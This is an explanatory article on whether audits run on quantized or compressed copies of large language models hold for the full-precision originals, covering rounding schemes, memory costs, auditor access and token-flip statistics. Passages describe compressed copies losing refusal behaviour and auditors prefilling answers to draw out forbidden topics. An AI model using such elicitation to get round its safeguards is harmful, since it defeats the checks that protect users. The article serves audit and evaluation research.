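# Validity of audits run on quantized or compressed versions of large models

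## What compression changes and what an audit claims

The largest language models fill the memory of many specialised processors, so engineers make compressed copies that store the model's numbers less precisely or leave some of them out. People who audit models for safety, bias or skill often examine such a copy. The reference model is the one they want to describe, usually the developer's release at its original numerical precision. An audit result transfers if it also holds for the reference model within a stated tolerance. Whether it transfers depends on how compression changed the numbers and on exactly what the auditor claims.

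A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. *Kimi K3*, the data sheet that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published with its 2026 model of the same name, lists 2.8 trillion of them. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token becomes a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers (93 in Kimi K3) that multiply it by their weights and add up the results. The intermediate numbers, called activations, differ with every input. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then selects either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process to generate the answer that an auditor reads.

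### Rounding weights by hand

Quantization rounds a model's numbers to a small set of allowed values so that each takes fewer bits to store. The number of bits per value is the bit width. Developers have long published models in 16-bit formats such as float16 and BF16, which can represent tens of thousands of values, while a 4-bit code can represent only sixteen.

The simplest scheme is round-to-nearest. In the version used by Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, all the weights that feed one output of a layer share a scale *s*:

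$$s = \frac{\max_i |w_i|}{2^{b-1}-1}, \qquad \hat{w}_i = s \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w_i}{s}\right)$$

Here *b* is the bit width, *w* is an original weight and *ŵ* is the value the compressed copy uses in its place. The denominator is the largest integer level, which is 7 at 4 bits and 127 at 8 bits. The file stores only the integers and the scale. For example, if the four weights are 0.42, −0.17, 0.08 and 0.02, the scale at 4 bits is 0.42 / 7 = 0.06, and the arithmetic is as follows.

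| Original weight | Divided by 0.06 | Stored integer | Value in the copy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.42 | 0 |
| −0.17 | −2.83 | −3 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| 0.08 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

In this example, no weight can move by more than 0.03, which is half the scale. At 8 bits, the scale falls to about 0.0033 and the largest possible error to less than 0.002, so 8-bit copies usually stay much closer to the original.

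The scheme's weak point is the maximum in the formula, because one large weight raises the scale and makes the rounding coarser for all the others. If the 0.42 weight were 2.10 instead, the scale would rise to 0.30. The weight −0.17 would then round to −0.30, and both 0.08 and 0.02 would round to zero.

Newer formats limit that damage by giving every small block of weights its own scale. In MXFP4, as *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) defines it, 32 consecutive values share a scale, and each value is a 4-bit floating-point number with a magnitude of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. The steps are finer near zero, where most weights lie. NVFP4, NVIDIA's format, uses the same magnitudes in blocks of 16 and adds one further scale for the whole table of weights. Including its share of the block scale, an NVFP4 weight takes up about 4.5 bits and an MXFP4 weight about 4.25.

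Researchers can study these effects without special hardware. Duan rounded the weights and stored the rounded values as ordinary floating-point numbers, which reproduces the rounding error exactly but saves no memory.

### Weights, activations and the cache

Weight-only quantization rounds the weights once, before anyone uses the model, and leaves the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes, at 16 bits. Activation quantization rounds the activations too, for every input while the model runs. W4A16 denotes weight-only quantization with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, and W4A4 denotes 4 bits for both.

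The difference matters to anyone who reads "4-bit" on a label. Khaki, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VR-SparseQuant*, tested both settings on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, using round-to-nearest. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the 16-bit model scored 77.1%, the W4A16 copy 76.8% and the W4A4 copy 72.6%. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, the scores were 87.8%, 71.1% and 58.9%. Thirty questions are very few, even averaged over three runs, and when Khaki and colleagues used a more careful rounding method, the W4A4 copy scored higher on AIME than the W4A16 copy. Their perplexity results were more consistent. Perplexity is lower, and therefore better, when a model gives more probability to the words that actually come next in a text, and rounding the activations raised it with every rounding method they tried on this model.

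The key-value cache is a third, easily overlooked set of numbers that can be compressed. It stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens so that the serving software need not recompute them while the model writes. In long conversations, it can grow large enough to be worth compressing. Whoever runs the model may be able to choose the cache's precision. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*, a page of deployment instructions, offers the same Kimi K3 weights with a 16-bit cache on one type of hardware and an 8-bit cache on another. For the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the serving software vLLM supports a cache whose main contents are in FP8 or NVFP4. Two services can therefore load identical weight files and still run slightly different models.

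### The common methods and formats

Some quantization methods use only the weights. Others also need calibration data, which is sample text run through the model to determine how to round. The names below recur throughout the research on compressed models.

| Name | What it does | Calibration data |
|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | Rounds a layer's weights step by step and adjusts the weights still to come, so that the layer's output on the sample text changes as little as possible | Yes |
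| AWQ | Finds the weights that meet large activations and scales them up before rounding, so that they lose less | Yes |
| NF4 | Stores weights in 4 bits, with sixteen levels spaced to suit numbers that follow a bell curve | No |
| LLM.int8() | Rounds weights and activations to 8-bit integers but leaves the few activation channels with extreme values at 16 bits | No |
| FP8 | Stores weights, activations or the cache as 8-bit floating-point numbers, whose steps widen as the numbers grow | Sometimes |
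| GGUF | A file format, from the llama.cpp project for running models on ordinary computers, that holds weights at many levels from about 8 bits (Q8_0) down to between 2 and 3 (Q2_K) | Optional |

GGUF is a container format, so calling a model "a GGUF model" doesn't specify its precision without the quantization level. Even the level's name leaves out some of the structure. For example, *QATFactory* (2026) describes Q4_K as storing weights in blocks of 256, each divided into eight sub-blocks of 32. Each sub-block has a scale and an offset, which the format also rounds.

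Bit width alone does not identify a compressed copy. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, ran six open models through several of these methods and measured how often each copy refused harmful requests. At the GGUF level Q4_K_M, no model's refusal rate moved by more than 2.7 percentage points, as scored by an AI judge. The largest move was 56.8 points among the AWQ copies and 51.4 among the GPTQ copies, at nominally the same 4 bits. The models were small (7 billion weights at most), and such wide gaps may partly reflect how those particular files were prepared. Two people who apply GPTQ to the same model with different calibration data, for example, produce different copies.

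Pruning is the other main way to compress a trained model. It removes weights, most simply by setting the smallest ones to zero, and leaves the rest at full precision. Distillation trains a second, usually smaller, model to imitate the outputs of the first. This second model has its own weights, so it counts as a substitute model, a different model that an auditor examines in place of the reference model. There is therefore less initial reason to expect the audit's findings to apply to the reference model.

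### Releases that are already low-precision

So far we have assumed that the original is a 16-bit model. That assumption is out of date for many of the largest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

The usual method is quantization-aware training. During training, the software rounds the weights before each pass through the model, so the updates favor weights that work well after rounding. In November 2025, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* described a model with "native INT4" (4-bit integer) weights that had gone through this process late in training. Moonshot AI applied it to Kimi K3 from supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) onward, using MXFP4 for the weights and a related 8-bit format for the activations.

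The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training software that keeps a master set of 32-bit weights, rounds part of them to 4 bits, and expands the result to 8 bits for the computation. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers using real 4-bit weights, and training reinforces the better ones. This stage therefore rewarded the behaviour of a 4-bit model. The 32-bit master set belongs to the training process, so it would be odd to treat it as the "true" model and the release as a degraded version.

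A "4-bit" model rarely has all its weights in 4 bits. The very large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer holds many alternative blocks of weights and a small router sends every token to a few of them (16 of 896 in Kimi K3). The experts make up most of the file, and developers compress them most. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has its expert weights in MXFP4, while the router, attention weights, input embeddings and output layer are not converted. Kimi K2 Thinking divides its weights the same way and keeps the unconverted parts in 16-bit numbers.

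Current releases vary in the details. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* is a deployment page for a model that DeepSeek last updated in October 2026. It lists MXFP4 for the routed experts, an 8-bit format for nearly everything else, and 16 bits for the embeddings and the output layer. The page labels the file "FP8", although more than half of the file's bytes hold 4-bit experts. DeepSeek also trained the model to work with its cache compressed to 4 bits.

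Sometimes more than one version of a model could serve as the reference. The repository page *GLM 5.3*, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, carries the tag "fp8", but Z.ai also has a separate 16-bit version. PhalaCloud, an outside company, says on the page *GLM-5.3-W4AFP8* that it made its compressed copy from the 16-bit version because starting from the 8-bit release would have meant rounding the expert weights twice. An auditor of GLM-5.3 could reasonably use either version as the reference and needs to say which. DeepSeek's V4 model card lists the base models, the versions before the final training stages, as mostly 8-bit and the finished models as a mix of 4-bit and 8-bit, so anyone who compares the two to see what the later training did is also comparing two formats.

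For gpt-oss and some models from the developer MiniMax, Khaki and colleagues had only 4-bit releases to work from, without 16-bit originals. The release itself is therefore the reference model, and a compressed copy is one made by rounding it again. Software can expand a 4-bit file to 16 bits, but the values stay rounded, so testing the expanded file does not test an unrounded model.

### Four conclusions an audit may draw

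An audit is a planned examination of a model that ends in a claim about it that others should be able to rely on. An auditor may report an average score, the outcome on a given test item, the presence of a behaviour, or its absence. These claims differ in strength, and much of the confusion about compressed copies comes from treating them alike.

An average score is the easiest result to carry over from one model to the other. Before testing, the auditor sets an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference that would be immaterial. The auditor then checks whether the net change (the difference between the two models' average scores on the same test) falls within that margin. This check is enough because errors in opposite directions cancel, and the average does not depend on which questions had different results.

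For the same reason, a stable average proves little about any single question. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight small models on the same items at 16 bits and after 8-bit and 4-bit quantization. On HaluEval, a 2,000-item test of whether a model prefers a correct answer to a made-up one, Gemma-3-1B's accuracy rose by 0.6 points in 4-bit NF4. Yet 7.8% of the items were item flips, meaning that their outcome differed between the reference model and the compressed copy, so the copy gained roughly 84 items and lost roughly 72. It would be fair to report that the model scores about the same in both versions, but if a developer used a list of the questions one version gets wrong to repair the other, a noticeable share of the list would not apply.

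A claim that a model can produce a certain behaviour can be tested directly, without relying on averages. Suppose an auditor finds a prompt that makes the compressed copy write working instructions for a crime. The auditor can then give the reference model the same prompt, several times if the software draws tokens at random. A single success shows that the reference model can do it too, but failure doesn't prove that it can't, because a slightly different wording might still work. Compressed copies are best suited to this kind of claim, because auditors can run the long search on the copy and use the reference model, which takes more computation, only to check the few prompts they find.

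Absence is the hard case. Say the compressed copy gives no harmful answer to 1,000 prompts that the auditor drew at random from some large collection. A standard rule of thumb (3 divided by the number of trials) then puts its rate of harmful answers on that collection below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. For the reference model the bound is looser:

$$r_{\text{ref}} \le r_{\text{copy}} + f$$

where each *r* is a model's rate of harmful answers and *f* is the share of prompts on which the copy behaves well and the reference model does not. The auditor has to learn *f* from somewhere. If he runs 100 of the prompts on the reference model and sees no harmful answer, *f* could still be as high as 3%, and the bound for the reference model comes to about 3.3%. But those 100 runs would have given a bound of 3% by themselves. The thousand runs on the copy bought him nothing. They become useful only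 if he has other grounds for believing that *f* is small, such as paired tests by other people on similar prompts with the same compression method, and then his claim of absence is only as good as that resemblance. Prompts that an attacker would choose, as opposed to prompts from a random draw, make the resemblance harder to defend.

A compressed copy of a model can keep its general quality and still lose safety behaviour, so a stable quality score does not show that the copy is as safe as the original. Kadadekar tested 45 combinations of model and compression method. In 9 of them, the quality score stayed within 2 points of the baseline or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. The largest fall was 68 points, in a GPTQ copy of the one-billion-weight Llama 3.2 whose answers scored better than the baseline's on similarity to reference answers. That figure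 comes from the study's direct measure of refusal. By the AI judge's separate count, no GPTQ copy's refusal rate changed by more than 51.4 points, so the size of the fall depends on how refusals are counted.

### Two directions of inference

An auditor who can afford to run only the compressed copy uses its results to draw conclusions about the reference model. A company that has a good audit of the reference model but serves a compressed copy to its customers needs to know whether the audit's findings still hold for the copy. Most published studies address the company's problem, starting with the 16-bit model and examining how quantization changed it.

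The auditor can use the same studies, because a paired measurement describes the difference between two models. Reversing the comparison changes the sign of the net change but not its size, and leaves the share of item flips unchanged. One set of paired tests therefore serves both purposes for claims about averages and the overall rate of disagreement.

For presence and absence the reader has to look at which way the items flipped. In the study by Abbas and colleagues the largest safety change occurred in SmolLM2-1.7B, which faced 520 harmful requests. In 4-bit NF4 its rate of non-refusal rose by 18.5 points, and 28.1% of the requests changed outcome. From these figures one can work out that the copy stopped refusing about 121 requests that the 16-bit model had refused, and started refusing about 25 that the 16-bit model had not. (A keyword detector did the counting, and it missed about a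 fifth of the refusals in a sample that human annotators had labelled, so the split is approximate.)

An auditor who tests the copy gets false alarms about the reference model on the 121 requests, which he can clear up by replaying them if he has any access to that model. If a company relies on an audit of the 16-bit model but deploys the copy, its customers will encounter these 121 failures, which the audit did not find. The 25 requests would be false alarms for the company, but an audit of the copy alone would have missed them, because the auditor sees a refusal and has no reason to replay the request. This is true even though the copy was less cautious overall than the reference model.

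## Why auditors work on compressed copies

Auditors usually accept the risk of such misses because of memory limits. To run at a useful speed, a model needs its weights in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the multiplications, and the largest open-weight models need more GPU memory than most research groups have.

### The memory arithmetic

The memory a model's weights need, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. For 70 billion weights, that is 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) compares these figures with the 80 GB of memory on an H100, a common data-centre GPU. The 16-bit model needs two H100s, while the 4-bit copy fits on one.

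| Number of weights | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

A server with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB of memory, so a trillion-weight model at 16 bits needs four servers, and its 4-bit copy needs one. Using several servers also makes the work harder, because researchers then have to fit their experiment code into the software that splits the model across machines (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, *NNsight and NDIF*, 2024). When Meta released the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, vLLM's developers published a guide to running it, *Announcing Llama 3.1 Support in vLLM* (2024), which recommended an 8-bit version to anyone with a single server.

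Some newer models are too large for one server even at 4 bits per weight. Kimi K3 was released with 2.8 trillion weights at roughly 4.25 bits each, or about 1.5 TB in total. To fit it on a 640 GB server, an auditor would have to compress it to less than 2 bits per weight, which is far coarser than the rounding the model was trained with.

The weights are only part of the bill. The key-value cache needs memory too, and MinIO's *KV Cache Sizing* works out how much for Llama-3.1-70B:

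$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes per token}$$

For each token, the key-value cache stores 8 keys and 8 values in each of the model's 80 layers. Each key or value consists of 128 numbers of 2 bytes. A conversation of 128,000 tokens therefore takes about 40 GB, which is more than the model's 4-bit weights. Together, the cache and weights nearly fill an H100's memory.

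Fine-tuning a model on new examples takes much more memory than running it. For every weight, the software has to store a gradient (a number showing how a small change in that weight would affect the model's error) and usually two running averages. At 4 bytes each, these and the weight itself take up 16 bytes. This estimate agrees with the 6.5 TB that engineers at the data company Snowflake started from for the 405-billion-weight Llama. They fit the model onto a single eight-GPU server only by combining several ways to save memory, including rounding the weights to 8 bits and using LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. So an auditor who fine-tunes a large model on modest hardware may end up with a compressed copy even when trying to avoid one.

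Researchers who study a model's internals also store its activations. DeepSeek V3 has 61 layers and 7,168 numbers per layer, so the activations for one token take up almost 0.9 MB at 16 bits per number. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) accumulated about 1 TB of activations from two models, which can at least be stored on ordinary disks.

### Which methods need the weights

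In many audits, the auditor only asks the model questions and reads the answers. A hosted interface, where the provider runs the model and the auditor pays per token, is enough for that and can be cheap. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested whether models asked to make a decision as of a past date draw on knowledge of later events. A full audit of a mid-priced commercial model cost $19 to $30.

Validity is also a reason to audit the hosted model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, because it provides evidence of how the specific system under audit behaves in practice, which a compressed copy on the auditor's own machine does not. But this argument assumes that the provider gives auditors and customers the same version, which outsiders have to take on trust unless the provider can supply something like a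 cryptographic proof of inference. It also assumes that the version stays the same. Jia found that one of the audit's main estimates could depend on the precision at which the provider served the model.

Other methods require access to the model's activations. For example, large models do better at some arithmetic and recall problems when a run of meaningless dots separates the question from the answer. The text alone doesn't reveal what the model is computing, but Brauer and colleagues could recover intermediate values, such as the two numbers the model was about to add, by reading the activations at the dots. No ordinary hosted service exposes activations, so they ran this part on 4-bit copies. They used a hosted interface for several of the purely behavioural tests, and the same split would suit many audits.

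Fine-tuning is useful because a model may be able to do something that it declines to do, or does badly, when asked. A short round of training can draw the ability out, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that this gives a more reliable upper bound on what the model can do. The auditor doesn't always need the weight files, because a developer can offer fine-tuning through an interface. The same paper classes this as grey-box access, which falls between querying alone and full access to the internals. The developer then controls what training the auditor may do, and the auditor has to negotiate for "unfiltered" fine-tuning.

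Forcing the start of an answer is a borderline case. If the auditor writes the first words, the model tends to continue from them. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) made models begin as if they were about to list forbidden topics, collected the topics that followed, and checked separately whether the model refused to discuss them. On Tulu-3-8B, a model with public safety-training data, this method found 83% of the 36 known topics, compared with 77% for direct questions. The difference was much larger on a version of DeepSeek-R1, where direct questions found none of the politically sensitive topics.

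Auditors who have the weights on their own machine can apply this technique with a line of code. Auditors who use a hosted interface can apply it only if the provider allows it. According to Rager and colleagues, Anthropic's interface for Claude allowed it in 2025, while those for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did not.

### Other ways to reach the full model

An auditor who wants to run the reference model of an open-weight release can rent the hardware, which costs very little for small models. Kadadekar's comparison of 16-bit and compressed models with 7 billion weights needed more memory than a 12 GB laptop GPU had, so he rented a 48 GB GPU for $0.77 an hour. He put the whole safety evaluation, 48,603 answers, at about 35 GPU-hours. Methods that retrain the model cost more, but not prohibitively so. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026)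 reports about 541 hours on rented H100 and H200 GPUs for a study that included 993 fine-tuning runs on its main set of test models alone. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that is around $1,600.

The price rises with the number of GPUs that have to run together. At the same assumed rate, the four servers for a trillion-weight model at 16 bits would cost $96 an hour, and the single server for its 4-bit copy would cost $24. Several weeks of auditing at the higher rate is expensive, but a few hours of checks on the full model is not. Cost is therefore a better reason to run most of an audit on a copy than to run all of it there.

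Auditors who qualify can use large models for free on shared research infrastructure. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University runs with US government funding, keeps large open models loaded on its own GPUs. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop, for example "read layer 16, change these three values, continue". The software sends these steps in a file to the server, which carries them out while the model runs and returns only the requested numbers. This lets many users share one loaded model. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, access is free but limited to people with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B among the models. The auditor should still ask at what precision the service has loaded the model, because its operator also has a reason to save memory.

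Other public services offer less. The US National Research Platform gives affiliated researchers free use of hosted open-weight models, but through an ordinary question-and-answer interface, according to UW–Madison's *National Research Platform (NRP)*. The platform also lends GPUs, including consumer cards with too little memory for large models at 16 bits. Argonne National Laboratory opened an AI service for Department of Energy researchers in 2026, according to Nextgov's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026).

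Outside auditors of a closed model have no weights to compress, so they depend on the developer for anything beyond the hosted interface. The developer can run their tests at full precision with access to all the model's internals. The auditors then don't need the hardware, but they lose much of their independence because they can't easily follow up an odd result or confirm that the developer ran the tests as specified.

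Secure access, in which outside evaluators work on the real model under the developer's safeguards, would solve both problems. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued for such access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* because auditors who have a model's weights, activations and gradients can mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still described such access as "currently highly limited" and outside access in general as dependent on the developer's discretion.

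Many researchers have avoided the memory problem by studying small or distilled models instead, but these differ more from the reference model than a compressed copy does. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on the internals of language models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a four-option test on which guessing gives 25%. Compared with such models, a 4-bit copy of a leading model looks like a fairly good compromise.

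### Studies that used a compressed copy

Brauer and colleagues are the clearest recent example because they state explicitly that they used 4-bit copies to fit the available GPU memory. They had three or four H200 GPUs, with at most about 600 GB of memory in total. The official release of DeepSeek V3 would not have fitted, because it stores 671 billion weights at 8 bits each.

The researchers' disclosure is unusually complete. They name the exact files they used, an AWQ copy of DeepSeek V3 and a copy of Kimi K2 published by the software company Red Hat. They also give the size of the blocks that share a scale and list the parts of each model that stayed at 16 bits. In the Kimi K2 copy, only the routed experts are in 4 bits. They repeated one of their DeepSeek V3 analyses on the official 8-bit release, and the main pattern held. That check covered one of their four tasks and one of the two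 models, so for Kimi K2 the reader has to assume that the compressed copy's internals closely resemble the original's.

*Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from retrieved documents and is built to run on one machine with about 48 GB of GPU memory. Its developers tried several models and report that they used 4-bit versions of all but the smallest, Gervásio 8B, and capped the context at 10,000 tokens to save memory. Comparing Gervásio with the larger models is therefore partly a comparison between precisions, and the tests can't show how any of the models handles longer text.

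*Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (2025) also targeted a single server, with eight GPUs, and tested 4-bit and 3-bit versions of DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight models. Because the study was about compression, its design included an 8-bit baseline. More often, the precision is a detail in an appendix. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which tests whether AI models can stand in for people when researchers evaluate explanations of AI decisions, lists four open-weight models in FP8 and one, Qwen3.5 122B, in 4-bit GPTQ. The study also used nine proprietary models through their providers' interfaces, where the provider chooses the precision.

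An earlier study shows how simple a check can be. In *LABOR-LLM*, Athey, Brunborg and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on survey records of people's careers to predict each worker's next job. They used a commercial platform to fine-tune at full precision, because they judged that an individual researcher would struggle to get the hardware (more than 112 GiB of GPU memory even for this small model). For the experiments, they rounded the weights to 8 bits to save computing resources. In an appendix, they compared the perplexity of the full-precision and 8-bit versions of the same fine-tuned model on test data from three US surveys. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely jobs.

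| Survey | Job records tested | Full precision | 8-bit copy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSID81 | 61,772 | 8.161 | 8.184 | 0.023 |
| NLSY79 | 51,593 | 8.309 | 8.329 | 0.020 |
| NLSY97 | 29,951 | 6.337 | 6.350 | 0.013 |

Athey and colleagues concluded that there was no significant difference between the 8-bit copy and the original. The standard errors they report, between 0.10 and 0.15, don't quite establish this, because they apply to each score separately. Both versions used the same records, so most of the uncertainty is shared and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The standard error of the difference is probably much smaller, and the 8-bit copy did slightly worse on all three surveys.

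Whether a shift of 0.02 matters depends on what the study uses the scores for. Its main claim is that the fine-tuned language model predicts jobs better than CAREER, an earlier model built for the task. On PSID81, a version of the 7B model trained without birth years beat CAREER by 0.28 points for people with a college degree and by 0.24 for those without, which is at least ten times the effect of rounding. For people without a degree in NLSY97, the lead was only 0.023, less than twice the rounding effect on that survey. Rounding made the language model look slightly worse, so it probably made the lead look smaller than it was. If Athey and colleagues had rounded CAREER instead, the same small shift would have made the lead look larger.

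## How rounding errors become changed answers

The perplexity shifts that Athey and colleagues measured are averages over tens of thousands of predictions, and they show that rounding changed the model's probabilities a little. Whether such a small change alters the words an auditor reads depends on how much of the rounding error remains after passing through the layers, and on how close the model already was to producing a different word.

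### From weights to token scores

The probabilities for the next token come from scores, with one score *z* for each token:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

A rounding error has to pass through the model's layers before it can change a score. Each layer adds its result to a list of running totals called the hidden state. In a compressed copy, every layer after the first receives a hidden state that is already slightly off and adds further error through its own rounded weights. One would expect these errors to do serious damage over 64 layers.

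The damage is much smaller than that, and Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*. They rounded Qwen3-32B and a version with random, untrained weights to 4-bit NVFP4. The rounded weights were about equally close to the originals in both models, but the error in the final hidden state was 5.5 times as large in the untrained one. In the trained model, the error a layer adds tends to point against the error it receives from earlier layers, so the two partly cancel. When Chen and colleagues changed the direction of the errors added in layers 17 to 48 so that they no longer opposed the received errors, the final relative error almost tripled.

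The remaining error turns the hidden state by about 12.5 degrees on average. A token's score depends on the angle between the hidden state and that token's weight vector. In a space with thousands of dimensions, turning the hidden state in an arbitrary direction changes each of these angles by only 0.16 degrees on average. The 4-bit copy lost only 0.43 percentage points of accuracy across six benchmarks, but its most probable next token differed from the original's (a "token flip") at 8.3% to 12.7% of positions, depending on the text.

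The hidden-state averages exclude about 0.28% of positions, where the cancellation failed and the copy's hidden state moved far from the original's. These positions do not always produce a bad output, but an auditor looking for rare failures would want to know about them.

### When the chosen token changes

Suppose the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Let *a* be the reference model's leading token, and write *ẑ* for the copy's scores. The copy chooses a different token exactly when, for some rival *b*,

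$$(\hat z_b - z_b) - (\hat z_a - z_a) > z_a - z_b$$

Rounding changes which token scores highest only if a lower-scoring token gains more on the top token than the gap between them. If *a* scores 5.0 and *b* scores 4.8, the gap is 0.2. If rounding then lowers *a* by 0.10 and raises *b* by 0.15, *b* gains 0.25 and the quantized copy outputs *b*. With a gap of 3.0, the same error would change nothing. An error that moves all the scores by the same amount never changes the choice, however large it is.

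Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) prove this condition in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* and show how much the size of the lead matters. They compared BF16 and FP16, two 16-bit formats that divide their bits differently between range and precision. TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-weight model, gave different answers to 59 of 100 school mathematics problems in the two formats on the same GPU. In 30 of those 59, the two leading tokens were exactly tied in BF16 where the answers first differed. Where the answers agreed, the median lead at comparable positions was 5.9. The errors inside the layers were about the same size whether or not the answers agreed.

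Across six models and three benchmarks, between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text in the two formats. So even the reference model has no single correct text for a given prompt. An auditor who finds different wording in a compressed copy's answers should first check how much two 16-bit runs differ.

### Two ways to measure the change

Counting token flips is one way to say how far a copy has moved. Reports on compressed models more often give a distance between the two models' probability distributions. With *p* for the reference model and *q* for the copy, the two common distances are

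$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p_v \ln\frac{p_v}{q_v}, \qquad \mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p_v - q_v|$$

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. Total variation (TV) is the share of probability that would have to move between tokens to turn one distribution into the other. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) points out that if the two models' random draws are coordinated as well as possible, they draw the same token with probability 1 − TV.

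Suppose two copies of a model have a vocabulary of three tokens, and the second copy is exactly twice as far from the reference as the first.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | TV | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | | |
| First copy | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.0035 |
| Second copy | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.0140 |

When a small change in the output distribution doubles in size, total variation doubles but KL divergence roughly quadruples. This is because KL has its minimum where the two distributions coincide, and near a minimum a smooth function grows with the square of the distance.

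If compression shifts the top token's lead over the runner-up by about ε, it can flip the token only at positions where that lead is smaller than roughly ε. Provided small leads of different sizes are about equally common, doubling ε doubles the number of such positions. Token flips therefore grow in proportion to total variation and to the square root of KL, so a copy with four times the KL should have about twice as many flips.

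By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), so a reader can calculate a ceiling on it from a published KL. That ceiling can be well above the actual value. For a plain 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Helcig and colleagues report an average KL of 0.037, which gives a ceiling of 13.6%, but they measured a total variation of about 4.2%.

### How well the square-root rule holds

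In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) tested this reasoning on 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights. The alterations were of nine kinds, including round-to-nearest, GPTQ, AWQ, three pruning methods, a compressed cache and plain random noise. The reference model and the copy each predicted every next token in the same fixed text, taken from one of five collections, so an early disagreement could not affect later ones.

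The ratio of the share of flipped tokens to the average total variation had a median of 1.05, and it fell between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. With an average total variation of 0.03, one can therefore expect about 3% of tokens to flip, and rarely fewer than 2.7% or more than 3.9%.

KL converts to a flip rate much less reliably. The ratio of flips to √KL ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 depending on the model and the text, so an average KL of 0.01 could mean 1.3% flips or 5.7%. Most of this variation comes from averaging KL over the text before taking the square root. For example, a text in which every position has a KL of 0.01 has the same average KL as one in which a tenth of the positions have 0.1 and the rest have zero. But the square roots average 0.10 in the first text and only 0.03 in the second, so the second should have about a third as many flips. Worked mathematics solutions resemble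 the second text, since the model is nearly certain of most tokens, while ordinary prose is closer to the first.

KL is still good enough for ranking copies of one model on one text. Among pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, it misordered 0.2%. For pairs that could differ in model and text, KL misordered 10.8% and total variation 1.3%. KL figures also can't be compared directly when their units differ. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) gives KL in bits per byte of text, whereas Felicio's figures are in nats per token.

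The ratio near 1 is an observed regularity. Felicio proves a weaker result, that a token can flip only if the total variation at that position is at least half the reference model's lead in probability. In the three-token example the lead is 0.05, so a flip requires a total variation of at least 0.025. This condition puts an upper limit on the flip rate, and real copies reached a median of 16% of that limit. The ratio is near 1 because compression moves token scores much as random noise would. Felicio calculated what random noise would do to each model's distributions, and the predicted ratios were off by 4.2% on average. The study did not test changes that are less like noise, such as fine-tuning, and these could behave differently.

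Felicio also registered predictions before collecting data for two more tests. The first used eight of the same models on solutions to Python programming tasks, a new kind of text.

| Registered prediction | Models that met it |
|---|---|
| Flips grow roughly with the square root of KL | 8 of 8 |
| The median ratio of flips to total variation lies between 0.76 and 1.29 | 8 of 8 |
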